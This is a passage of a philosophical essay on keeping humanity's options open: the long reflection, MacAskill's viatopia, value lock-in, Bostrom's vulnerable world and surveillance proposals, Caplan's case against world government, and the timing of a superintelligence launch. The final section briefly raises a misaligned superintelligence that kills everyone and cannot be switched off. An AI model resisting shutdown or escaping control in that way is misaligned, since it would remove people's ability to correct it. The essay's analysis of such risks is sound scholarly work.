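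They differ when q changes and T does not. With a fixed limit, the regulator spends as much on a species with a one in a thousand chance of being useful as on one with an even chance. This is wasteful if she can estimate the chances, but it may be sensible if she can't, or if developers would manipulate her estimates. The rule also shifts the burden of proof to those who want to destroy something, who must show that protecting it would cost too much. Someone who believes in expected value could adopt the standard for these practical reasons. It would then help them make better decisions with poor information, but it would protect nothing that a good calculation leaves out.

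Weiss's trust is harder to express as a high value placed on open options. A trustee may not gamble with a beneficiary's property merely because the odds are good, even though she could take the same gamble with her own money. Suppose two countries are each about to impose a permanent regime on a million people, and a government can stop them only by imposing one on a different million. If the government only placed a very high value on open options, it would do so, because one million people would lose them instead of two. A government that believed it had a duty not to take away other people's power to decide might refuse, and no value placed on options, however high, would explain the refusal.

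The French law also reserves the final decision on closure for a future Parliament, even if Andra's engineers could choose a better date. An ordinary expected-value calculation would count Parliament's choice only as a means to a better decision. Ian Carter holds that freedom has value apart from how people use it, and on his view a calculation could count the loss of choice as a further harm. But the rule is about who has the authority to decide, and including that harm does not settle the question.

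Such a duty cannot be absolute when the danger is extinction, because a trust needs beneficiaries. In the Strong World Government case, the break-even risk was 5 percent if the only loss was in the quality of the future. A person who thought we owed later generations the power to govern themselves might refuse the government at a risk of 10 percent, but hardly at 90 percent. If she changed her mind at 15 percent, she would be acting as if the loss of self-government were worth another 10 percent of the future's value, on top of the 5 percent already counted. None of the four rules supplies that figure. Her reason for refusing may not be an estimate of value, but when both choices are irreversible she still has to decide how much risk it justifies.

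## Aiming for a flexible intermediate state instead of a utopia

A rule for protecting options helps people decide what to avoid, but they still need something to aim for. They could design the best society they can think of and try to make it permanent, or they could aim for a society that is in a good position to choose and leave the final choice to people who will know more. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill have each proposed a version of the second approach.

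### From a sustainable state to a sustainable trajectory

People usually call a practice sustainable if they could continue it indefinitely. In his 2013 paper on maxipok, Bostrom argued that humanity should aim for a sustainable trajectory, meaning a course of development with good prospects of avoiding existential catastrophe, instead of a sustainable state. A hiker crossing a desert drinks her water faster than she can replace it, but she would be wrong to camp forever at the last well. Similarly, a country that mines far more metal to build wind turbines and solar panels uses up ore it can't replace, but may improve its long-term prospects.

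Bostrom wanted humanity to reach a state with much better judgement, a much greater ability to coordinate and much more advanced technology, without its values becoming corrupted on the way. Technology and coordination would widen the range of things people could do, and better judgement would help them choose. He did not assume the fastest route was best, because a civilization that acquired very destructive technology before it could coordinate might not survive.

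Ord arranged a similar idea into three stages in *The precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then works out its aims during the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested in a passage reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* that such a period might be justified before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars.

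Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years. Ord suggested centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years. In 2018 MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years.

Ord would have humanity secure itself against existential risk first and then reflect on how to live. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, raises the objection that people must weigh reducing existential risk against keeping moral options open throughout, so separating the two stages may not make sense. For example, a global institution strong enough to provide existential security would settle much about which ways of life are allowed before people had begun to reflect on how they should live.

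### Viatopia, utopia and piecemeal reform

MacAskill helped to popularize the long reflection, but he now treats it as one version of a broader goal. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) calls this goal viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He is writing about the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, which he thinks could force people to quickly make decisions about the whole future.

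He argues that we can often recognize a good waystation without knowing the destination. A teenager with no idea what she wants to do in life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Travellers lost in the wilderness should climb to higher ground, wherever they eventually decide to go.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and then trying to build it. Plato's *Republic* and many later designs look dystopian to modern readers, and he expects our descendants to be just as appalled by our designs. He thinks this is a bad record even without counting the atrocities people have committed in the name of utopias.

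MacAskill also rejects the approach that the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called "protopianism". Its followers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without acting on any large view of where society should go. He sees much merit in this, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. People would then have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and better coordinated. He thinks the piecemeal approach either leaves such questions unanswered or encourages people to take quick gains at the expense of the long term.

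Popper defended piecemeal reform partly because it is easier to reverse. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that when people change one institution at a time, their mistakes do limited damage and are fairly easy to correct. He and MacAskill largely share the aim of keeping mistakes correctable. Popper's method is weakest when the solution to an urgent problem is itself permanent, like the world government that stops the bioterrorists. A careful follower of Popper might reject that solution because its mistakes would be hard to correct, but she would have to look well beyond the urgent problem to see this.

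A commenter, Simon, asked MacAskill for cases where the two approaches recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want wealth, knowledge and safety. One possible example is a ban on settlement outside the solar system before 2100, which MacAskill suggested in a February 2026 podcast interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argued that the first settlers might gain an advantage that nobody could later overcome. No urgent problem requires that ban today, so a piecemeal reformer would have little reason to think of it.

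### What a viatopia might contain

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

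A society could have all of these under the immortal dictator whom MacAskill and Assadi describe, so he adds conditions that would help it steer. Preserving a wide variety of possible futures is only one of them. People should also be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and public debate should let better arguments win over time. Decisions should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

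These further conditions are a partial answer to Rozendal's argument that an option is worth little unless later people are able and motivated to use it. MacAskill wants to create that ability and motivation instead of hoping that survivors will have them. He describes the list as provisional and has left a concrete account of viatopia to later essays.

David Mathers, another commenter, noticed that the list does not mention concentrations of power or wealth. MacAskill addressed power in the same interview with Rob Wiblin. He strongly favours distributing power, but he thinks the opposite view is "not an insane view", because if many groups could destroy humanity, one powerful actor might be the safest guide through the dangerous period. But he thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. Dictators have often been sadistic or psychopathic, and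 a ruler with no equals rarely hears the disagreement that improves people's ideas.

MacAskill also mentions other people's proposals that could be read as viatopias. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" in which communities pursue different visions of the good life, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its vision on the rest. MacAskill's own version depends on people's free choices leading the best societies to prevail over time. That outcome seems doubtful if some people cannot afford to leave, or if communities attract members in ways that have little to do with the quality of life there.

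Simon thought well-regulated markets might be enough. Ord replied that economists' theorems do not show that markets maximize social welfare. Without market failures, a market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that outcome could include a splendid life for one person and misery for eight billion. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be a large part of the plan.

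Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, states a similar aim in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company does not expect humanity to handle the transition to powerful AI perfectly, but hopes people will at least end up in a good position to correct mistakes.

### What the definition allows

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who objects to how a dictator came to power can count that against the outcome, even if he rules well.

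By this standard we are a long way from viatopia. On Forethought's illustrative figures, the world today can expect about 8 percent of the best feasible value, and removing all risk of extinction would raise this only to 10 percent. That would not be enough to reach viatopia, because the expected quality of the future would also have to be at least five times as high.

The precise definition also leaves out the word "intermediate", so a society can qualify without having any options left. In the toy model used to value flexibility, locking in institutions immediately was worth 0.68. If the model's right settlement is a best feasible outcome, the founders' society is a viatopia even though nobody can ever change it. It would not meet MacAskill's shorter definition, because it is a final state.

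The definition does not require safety either. A society could have an even chance of extinction this century but be certain to achieve a best feasible outcome if it survives. Its expected value would be exactly 50 percent of the best feasible value, so it would just qualify, even though very low catastrophic risk is on MacAskill's list. It would probably fail his alternative definition, which is for people who doubt that value can be measured numerically. That version requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

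A threshold also cannot rank two societies that both pass it. In the toy model, if the open society has an added catastrophe risk of 30 percent and its members have an even chance of correcting a mistake, it is worth about 0.59, while the locked-in society is worth 0.68. Both are viatopias, but someone who maximizes expected value would choose the locked-in one. The founders would therefore still have to compare expected values, just as they would without the concept of viatopia.

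The benchmark also depends on today's prospects, and the worse they are, the easier the test may be to pass. Suppose excellent futures had only a one in 100,000 chance, and the next best kind was half as good but fairly likely. The 99.99th percentile would fall among the next best kind, so a society certain to reach that kind of future, and nothing better, would score 100 percent.

People will have to use the list, because no one has the ideal observer's probabilities. But MacAskill does not say which item should take priority when two conflict. For example, more powerful technology may increase catastrophic risk, and the surveillance needed to reduce that risk may discourage people from questioning their values.

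Stability and openness conflict more directly. In the toy model, staying open gave people a 50 percent chance of correcting a wrong settlement and a 10 percent chance of abandoning a right one, which added 0.112 to the value of the future. If the society made its institutions harder to overturn and this halved both chances, the gain would also halve, to 0.056. If the change instead prevented people from ever abandoning a right settlement and lowered the chance of correcting a wrong one only to 40 percent, the gain would rise to 0.128. Stability therefore helps only if it obstructs mistakes more than corrections, and the people who design the institutions would need to know which changes will be mistakes.

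Wiblin raised a related difficulty with MacAskill, who wants to make an open-ended process permanent without making any outcome permanent. If lock-in is easy, it is easier to make the process permanent but harder to keep outcomes from becoming permanent too. MacAskill accepted that this is a tension. He gave the United States Constitution as an example of what he calls "lock-out", since at least in its ideal form it entrenches free speech and a process for adapting over time.

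### Whether the reflection would ever end

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that a long reflection would need far more control over people than its supporters suppose. He says practically irreversible change is common because many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would take enormous resources. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few specific disasters such as nuclear war.

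On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that people would grow used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so. The long reflection might then last forever and become the permanent settlement it was meant to prevent.

Ord meant something less drastic. He expected people to keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice during the reflection, and thought many would take only a passing interest in it. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important decisions. If the reflection consisted only of a ban on settling other star systems, the two would disagree less.

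But a limited ban would not stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes. People's values would keep shifting with technology, fashion and economic pressure, and after a thousand years their conclusions might depend more on those influences than on argument. Supporters of a long reflection have to accept either some of this drift or some of the control that Hanson fears. Someone who expects the alternative to be an AI that destroys humanity could still prefer a long reflection with a great deal of control.

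### Deciding a month at a time

MacAskill has also proposed reaching a long reflection through a series of short ones. In his October 2025 Forethought essay, *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he describes how a society could use a short period of reflection to decide whether it needs a longer one. This reverses the process by which a dictator turns a short period of power into a longer one.

In his main example, the country that leads in AI pauses its most advanced development for one month. At the end of the month, its leaders may decide they need another, and later several more. MacAskill thinks a country could make such a pause alone without losing its lead, whereas a pause of several decades is much harder to achieve. The leaders would also know more when they decided how long to wait, and would have better AI advisers than we have now. In another example, representatives of every country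 have a month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If they cannot agree on a permanent one, they can adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate.

This proposal addresses Hanson's worry about vetoes, because a small group that blocked a renewal would end the pause, not prolong it. But it also makes the reflection easy to cut short. Suppose each renewal lasts twice as long as the period before it. Ten renewals would extend a one-month pause to about 170 years, but if each had a 90 percent chance of passing, the chance that all ten passed would be only 35 percent. If the pause were renewed one month at a time with the same odds, the chance that the first twelve renewals all passed would be 28 percent.

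MacAskill hopes the chances would improve over time, because a little reflection may show people that they need much more. But support for a pause could also weaken as its drawbacks grew and rival countries caught up. Whoever holds power at the time also decides each renewal, and a government that enjoyed its temporary powers might renew them for reasons unrelated to reflection.

### Whether people would reflect well

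Even a safe reflection of the right length would achieve little if people reasoned badly. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a debate is working. He thinks most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make this worse or fail to improve it enough. He believes we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

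Dai also thinks that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and that they lose status by admitting it. If so, participants in a public deliberation may never openly discuss one of the main influences on its result. *The Long (Self-)Correction* makes the related argument that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realize how bad they are. On this view, people would first have to spend a long time correcting these flaws, and might fail.

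Mathers asked why we should be better at designing a viatopia than a utopia. If we are equally bad at both, he said, switching to viatopia is useless or even harmful. One reply draws on MacAskill's teenager, whose parents can be right that school is useful without knowing what career she will choose. But they know this because millions of people have been through school, and no society has been through a viatopia. The reply is more convincing for the societal primary goods, which people with very different aims have long found useful, than for the steering conditions. We have much less experience of institutions that reliably make better moral arguments win.

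Jordan Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, distinguishes two problems that would remain even if people could reflect well. They must agree to reflect before making large, nearly irreversible changes, and then they must act on their conclusions. Arel is optimistic about both. He thinks most people are content once their main needs are met, so a rich society could satisfy them while holding back the most dangerous technologies. But contented people may also have little interest in changing course after reflecting, and a society that never acts on its conclusions gains little from having kept its options open.

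Arel also discusses an alternative in which people reflect carefully at every step and never try to settle everything in one process. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter went further, suggesting that humanity should always remain a viatopia and treat every answer as provisional. This would avoid a permanent mistake about the final aim. But some of the best futures may require irreversible commitments, and a society that refused all such commitments would lose those futures, just as it would if it made the wrong choice.

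### What it would cost to wait

By Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay, a long reflection may lose very little, since even a million years of waiting is only about 0.1 percent of a billion-year future. Any remaining danger matters more than the delay. The table shows how low the risk of catastrophe would have to be if people accepted a total risk of 5 percent during the reflection.

| Length of the reflection | Highest acceptable risk per century |
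|---|---|
| 500 years | 1% |
| 30,000 years | 0.017% |
| 1 million years | 0.0005% |

A reflection lasting a few centuries would be tolerable in a moderately safe world, but one lasting a million years would be tolerable only if the risk were as low as about one in 200,000 per century. Ord's first stage therefore has to reduce risk much further for the longest proposals than for his own. The longer periods would also need to produce enough new insight to justify the extra risk, even though people would probably settle the easier questions early.

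MacAskill no longer thinks viatopia has to last long. Superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the reflection might take only months, though it could take thousands of years if people insisted on working through the arguments themselves. Finishing in months would depend on trusting AI advisers about values, the area where Dai expects AI to do harm.

The harm from a slow reflection would fall mostly on people alive now. About 60 million people die every year, and if advanced technology could prevent many of those deaths, even a decade's delay would be a great loss to the people who died waiting. That loss is negligible in Bostrom's calculation, but someone who thinks we owe more to people who already exist could reasonably reject a reflection lasting several centuries, because nobody now living would benefit from it.

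Other critics think MacAskill should emphasize delay more. Tristan Katz, commenting on his essay, argued that the priority should be to postpone superintelligence until people can make it safe. He worried that describing a good society after superintelligence would give readers the wrong idea. Arel adds that a country that held back alone might become uncompetitive, so the reflection would probably need international agreement. The more countries that have to take part, and the longer they have to wait, the closer this comes to the intrusive global coordination that Hanson warned about.

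## Keeping a society open without leaving it exposed

Every proposal to keep humanity's options open depends on people continuing to leave them open, and some people will want to close them. A movement that is certain of its religion or ideology has little reason to let later generations choose another. To keep the options open, its opponents have to stop every attempt to close them. If there were a 2 percent chance per generation that some group would close the options for good, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be about even.

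A society can also close itself by legal means. In March 1933 more than two thirds of the deputies present in the German Reichstag voted for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without them.

Even groups that would prefer an open world may try to lock in their own values first. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that rivals would have no reason to race if everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*). They would then be less likely to skimp on precautions against an AI takeover or to use military force to stay ahead.

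Suppose two blocs each value an open world at 10, a world locked into their own values at 6, and a world locked into the other's values at 0. A bloc that locks in its values first gets 6 for certain. A bloc that holds back gets 10 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, so it should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will. Both blocs prefer the open world, but they need some way to reassure each other that they will hold back.

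In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that the book mixes up two routes to lock-in. In one, a lasting power takes over the world. Values might also stop changing without a conqueror, for instance if competition between cultures eliminated all but a few. In an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and sustain diversity.

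### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill recognizes that an open society needs some permanent protection. In what he calls the lock-in paradox, people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of his book, says he wants a "morally exploratory" world with free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities that could try out different political arrangements. Each of these restricts somebody. A universal right to leave a society, for example, prevents governments from keeping their citizens in.

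Several countries have constitutional clauses that protect a few principles from amendment. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, who remembered the Enabling Act, forbade amendments affecting certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the country's division into states. They left nearly everything else open to change, and German legislators have since amended the constitution more than sixty times.

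A ban on future constitutional amendments can also protect something terrible. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War made it irrelevant before it could be adopted.

The German clause mostly protects people's power to decide, while the American one would have taken a decision away from them. The distinction is imperfect, since people interpret human dignity differently, but it explains why someone who wants to keep options open could support the German clause and reject the American one.

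Unamendable clauses are also weaker than they look, because somebody has to interpret them. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. In 2015 Supreme Court judges declared the limit inapplicable, and Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. An AI that enforced a constitution indefinitely, as MacAskill and Assadi imagine, might remove this weakness, but it would also make a mistaken clause much more dangerous.

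Schliesser asks who gave anyone the authority to choose the clauses. MacAskill writes that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. Schliesser replies that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without the consent of the living, let alone of future people. Many people hold closed-minded or morally cautious views, and he thinks a theory that takes disagreement seriously must at least tolerate them. He predicts indignation and political resistance if it doesn't. There are therefore both moral and practical reasons to fix as little as possible.

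### Bostrom's case for closing some options

An open society might also leave people free to destroy it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

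Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

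The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No mechanism reliably solves the most serious coordination problems between states.
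- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers changing the third feature but does not expect much from it. If one determined person is enough to cause the harm, he suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The remaining remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

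To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. But policing within each country would not stop states from attacking each other when they gained by striking first. Nor would it help if one country refused to monitor its citizens and someone there could start a pandemic that killed billions. For these cases he thinks the world would need an authority able to compel states.

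He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to agree before it operates. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis.

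Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and gives no probability that it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He reaches no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He writes that a harmful ideology that captured a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This would be worse than anything in modern history, but humanity could recover from it. Someone who accepted a permanent world government to prevent it would be giving up something humanity could never get back. Bostrom also mentions a stricter hypothesis, in which the default result is existential catastrophe, and that version makes a much stronger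 case for an irreversible arrangement.

### Caplan's case against world government

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that a government formed to save humanity could be a greater danger than the threats it was meant to prevent. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), begins with why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and in the Soviet Union and China the system softened because new leaders did not want to continue it. Caplan rejects the idea that these regimes failed because they governed badly, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions were starving.

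Caplan thinks those leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals, who might eventually overthrow it. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with. With no rivals, it could also stagnate safely. New technology might also solve the problem of succession. A regime could use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the ruling party, or extend the leader's life so that he never needed a successor.

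Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same technology exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
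| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically or not at all. The danger is that it might decay later, with no free country left outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not escape by moving elsewhere.

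Caplan concedes that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people often exaggerate the dangers that seem to call for such action and underrate doing nothing. He does not exaggerate the risk of totalitarianism either, and wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Worlds that unite may differ in other ways from worlds that don't, so Caplan's figures do not show that unification would multiply the risk of a thousand-year tyranny by 250. Such a tyranny might also end, making it a brief episode in a very long future. But if unification caused the whole difference, one in five of these tyrannies never ended, and a permanent one was at least as bad as extinction, world government would add about 5 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe. That added risk would outweigh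 the benefit of removing a 1 percent risk of extinction that lasted only this century, but not one that would otherwise recur in each of the next ten centuries, totaling about 9.6 percent. The choice between Bostrom's remedies and Caplan's caution depends on how long the danger would last and whether milder measures could contain it.

### Treaties that lapse unless renewed

MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorization clauses, one of the milder measures, particularly for laws and treaties about space resources and the rights of digital beings. Such a clause preserves the option of dropping a treaty, because opponents need only withhold their consent to renewing it.

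The danger returns when the treaty lapses. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so its limits had to end by February 2026 whether or not either country felt safer. A member of an expiring treaty could defect early by preparing for the expiry, or demand concessions in return for renewal. Negotiators could reduce both problems by writing in looser limits that take effect when the treaty lapses.

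Renewal can also make a temporary treaty permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Many people think they were right, but a treaty with a serious flaw could become permanent in the same way.

### A temporary ban on claiming space

MacAskill and Assadi also propose an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. A ban would leave the decision about who has access to other worlds to people who had thought about it for longer.

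It would also keep everyone close together, where one catastrophe could reach them all. A ban on leaving the solar system would matter less for safety this century than a ban on settling Mars, because no one could build a self-sufficient colony around another star soon.

Any state or company able to launch a probe could break a ban on launches, and one launch might be enough to defeat it. The probe would be hard to recall, and if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi think, nobody could take back what it claimed. If the chance of a successful breach were 0.5 percent a year, a ban that ran until 2100 would have about a 31 percent chance of failing. The existing rules are also loose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a member can withdraw on a year's notice. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the resources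 they extract there.

If nobody cheated, the ban might never end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims with no end date, and it is still in force. A similar freeze in space would do much more harm if the best futures required reaching other stars. An end date would help, but the people alive then would have grown up with the ban and might renew it out of habit.

### Powerful AI in several hands

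MacAskill and Assadi suggest that no single country or company should dominate the institutions likely to govern artificial general intelligence, to keep anyone from using it to lock in their values. If one group went wrong, others could then resist or correct it.

A society can disperse control by letting many organizations act alone or by requiring them to agree, and the two approaches carry opposite risks. If ten organizations run their own systems, and each has a 1 percent chance of using its system catastrophically, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. Bostrom points out that when actors can each do something alone, the chance that one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. If all ten must agree before anyone uses a shared system, a catastrophic use becomes very unlikely, as long as their failings are independent. But each can now block something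 necessary. If each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, they will fail to act about 65 percent of the time.

Whoever has the lead is most likely to defect, because they give up the most by sharing. In 2008 Caplan thought it highly implausible that one country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread it. If he is right, control of it will spread without much help, and misuse is the main worry. Otherwise, having many independent countries will not protect anyone unless they also share control of the technology.

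Dispersed control can also become hard to reverse if the present holders agree to exclude newcomers. Caplan makes a related point with George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian superstates divide the world and prop one another up through constant war. None of their officials can see a freer society, so a few rulers may keep options closed almost as well as a single ruler could.

### Deciding in stages

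France's staged plan for its nuclear repository and MacAskill's month-long pauses both break a large decision into smaller ones. After each stage, people can use what they have learned to decide whether to continue. But the original danger remains while they decide, and those who govern between stages could break the agreement by doing things that the next vote cannot undo.

Moving in stages can also produce an outcome people never chose. Caplan notes that the European Economic Community gradually became the European Union, and thinks other regional unions might follow and eventually merge. He also imagines countries replacing many environmental treaties with a single one, putting economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, and then creating a global agency to enforce the treaty. Because environmental rules affect so much of the economy, the agency would take over much of what governments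 do now. Each step might win a fair vote, although few voters would have supported the result at the start.

Voting at every stage is not enough. If each of five steps left an 80 percent chance of undoing it, the chance of undoing all five would be only about a third. The test retrievals of nuclear waste that French law requires are a useful precaution because they show whether a step can actually be undone. A new international body could face a similar test. Before gaining further powers, it might have to return its existing ones to its members for a year to show that they could still manage without it.

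### The least that must be fixed

A rule probably belongs in the fixed part of a constitution only if breaking it once could end people's ability to correct everything else. A rule against cancelling elections passes this test, and so does a rule against making a pathogen that could kill everyone. Rules about tax rates, family law and most other things governments argue about fail it, because future generations can correct mistakes in them.

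Caplan's reasoning would add a rule against merging all countries into one. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's argument, since a country outside a world government might also be outside its inspections. But Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise devastate civilization, which is much less than a full world government. He also suggests partial steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

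Independent countries could therefore share inspectors for a short list of weapons and differ about nearly everything else. Their citizens could still compare societies and move between them. The countries would still be exposed to dangers not on the list. They would also have to stop the inspectorate from growing like Caplan's environmental agency, perhaps by requiring every member's consent to lengthen the list.

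Whether people should be able to amend even these rules depends on how sure the founders are of them. Under the toy model's condition for drift, if the founders are 95 percent sure a rule is right, it is worth leaving open to amendment only if later people would be more than 19 times as likely to correct it if it was wrong as to abandon it if it was right. On those terms, a rule against permanent dictatorship might well be worth making unamendable, but few other rules would be.

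One compromise is to make the fixed rules very slow to amend. An amendment might need two votes thirty years apart, so that a faction with a 10 percent chance of winning each vote would have a 1 percent chance of winning both. That chance would be higher if the first victory gave the faction power to influence the second vote, so the amendment should have no effect until it had passed both votes. Judges could still reinterpret the rules in the meantime, as they did in Honduras, which is a reason to have more than one court interpret them.

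A short list of fixed rules also partly answers Schliesser, because communities could keep closed-minded views as long as they did not impose them on others and let their members leave. Such rules would still not settle whether a community may raise its children so that they never want to leave.

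## When to take an irreversible step: the timing of superintelligence

With superintelligence, unlike in the Strong World Government case, taking the irreversible step is the risky choice and keeping options open is the safe one. A superintelligent AI whose goals differed from ours might kill everyone, and people might be unable to switch it off. Waiting keeps the choice open and gives researchers time to make the system safer, but it also delays any benefits, and some people die before they can receive them.

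Mathematicians call the choice of when to take a one-time step an optimal stopping problem. The government that wanted to flood a valley faced a simple version with two possible dates. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which date would be best for people now alive if people could launch superintelligence at any time. He treats the launch as a single event, though he accepts that companies may release the technology in many small steps.

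About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching one to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

### Now or never

Suppose first that people must launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

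(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent. This is a break-even risk like the earlier ones, except that people now run the risk by committing. It depends heavily on how much life a successful launch would add. If the launch would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

Bostrom does not conclude that we should accept a 97 percent risk, because people can also launch superintelligence later. At risks that high, a later launch is usually much better if safety research is making progress.

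### How long to wait

In the next version people choose the launch date t, in years from now. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀, or 1/40, before the launch, and m₁, or 1/1,400, after a successful one. The number of years she can expect to live is

[1 − exp(−m₀t)] ÷ m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × [1 − p₀ exp(−rt)] ÷ m₁.

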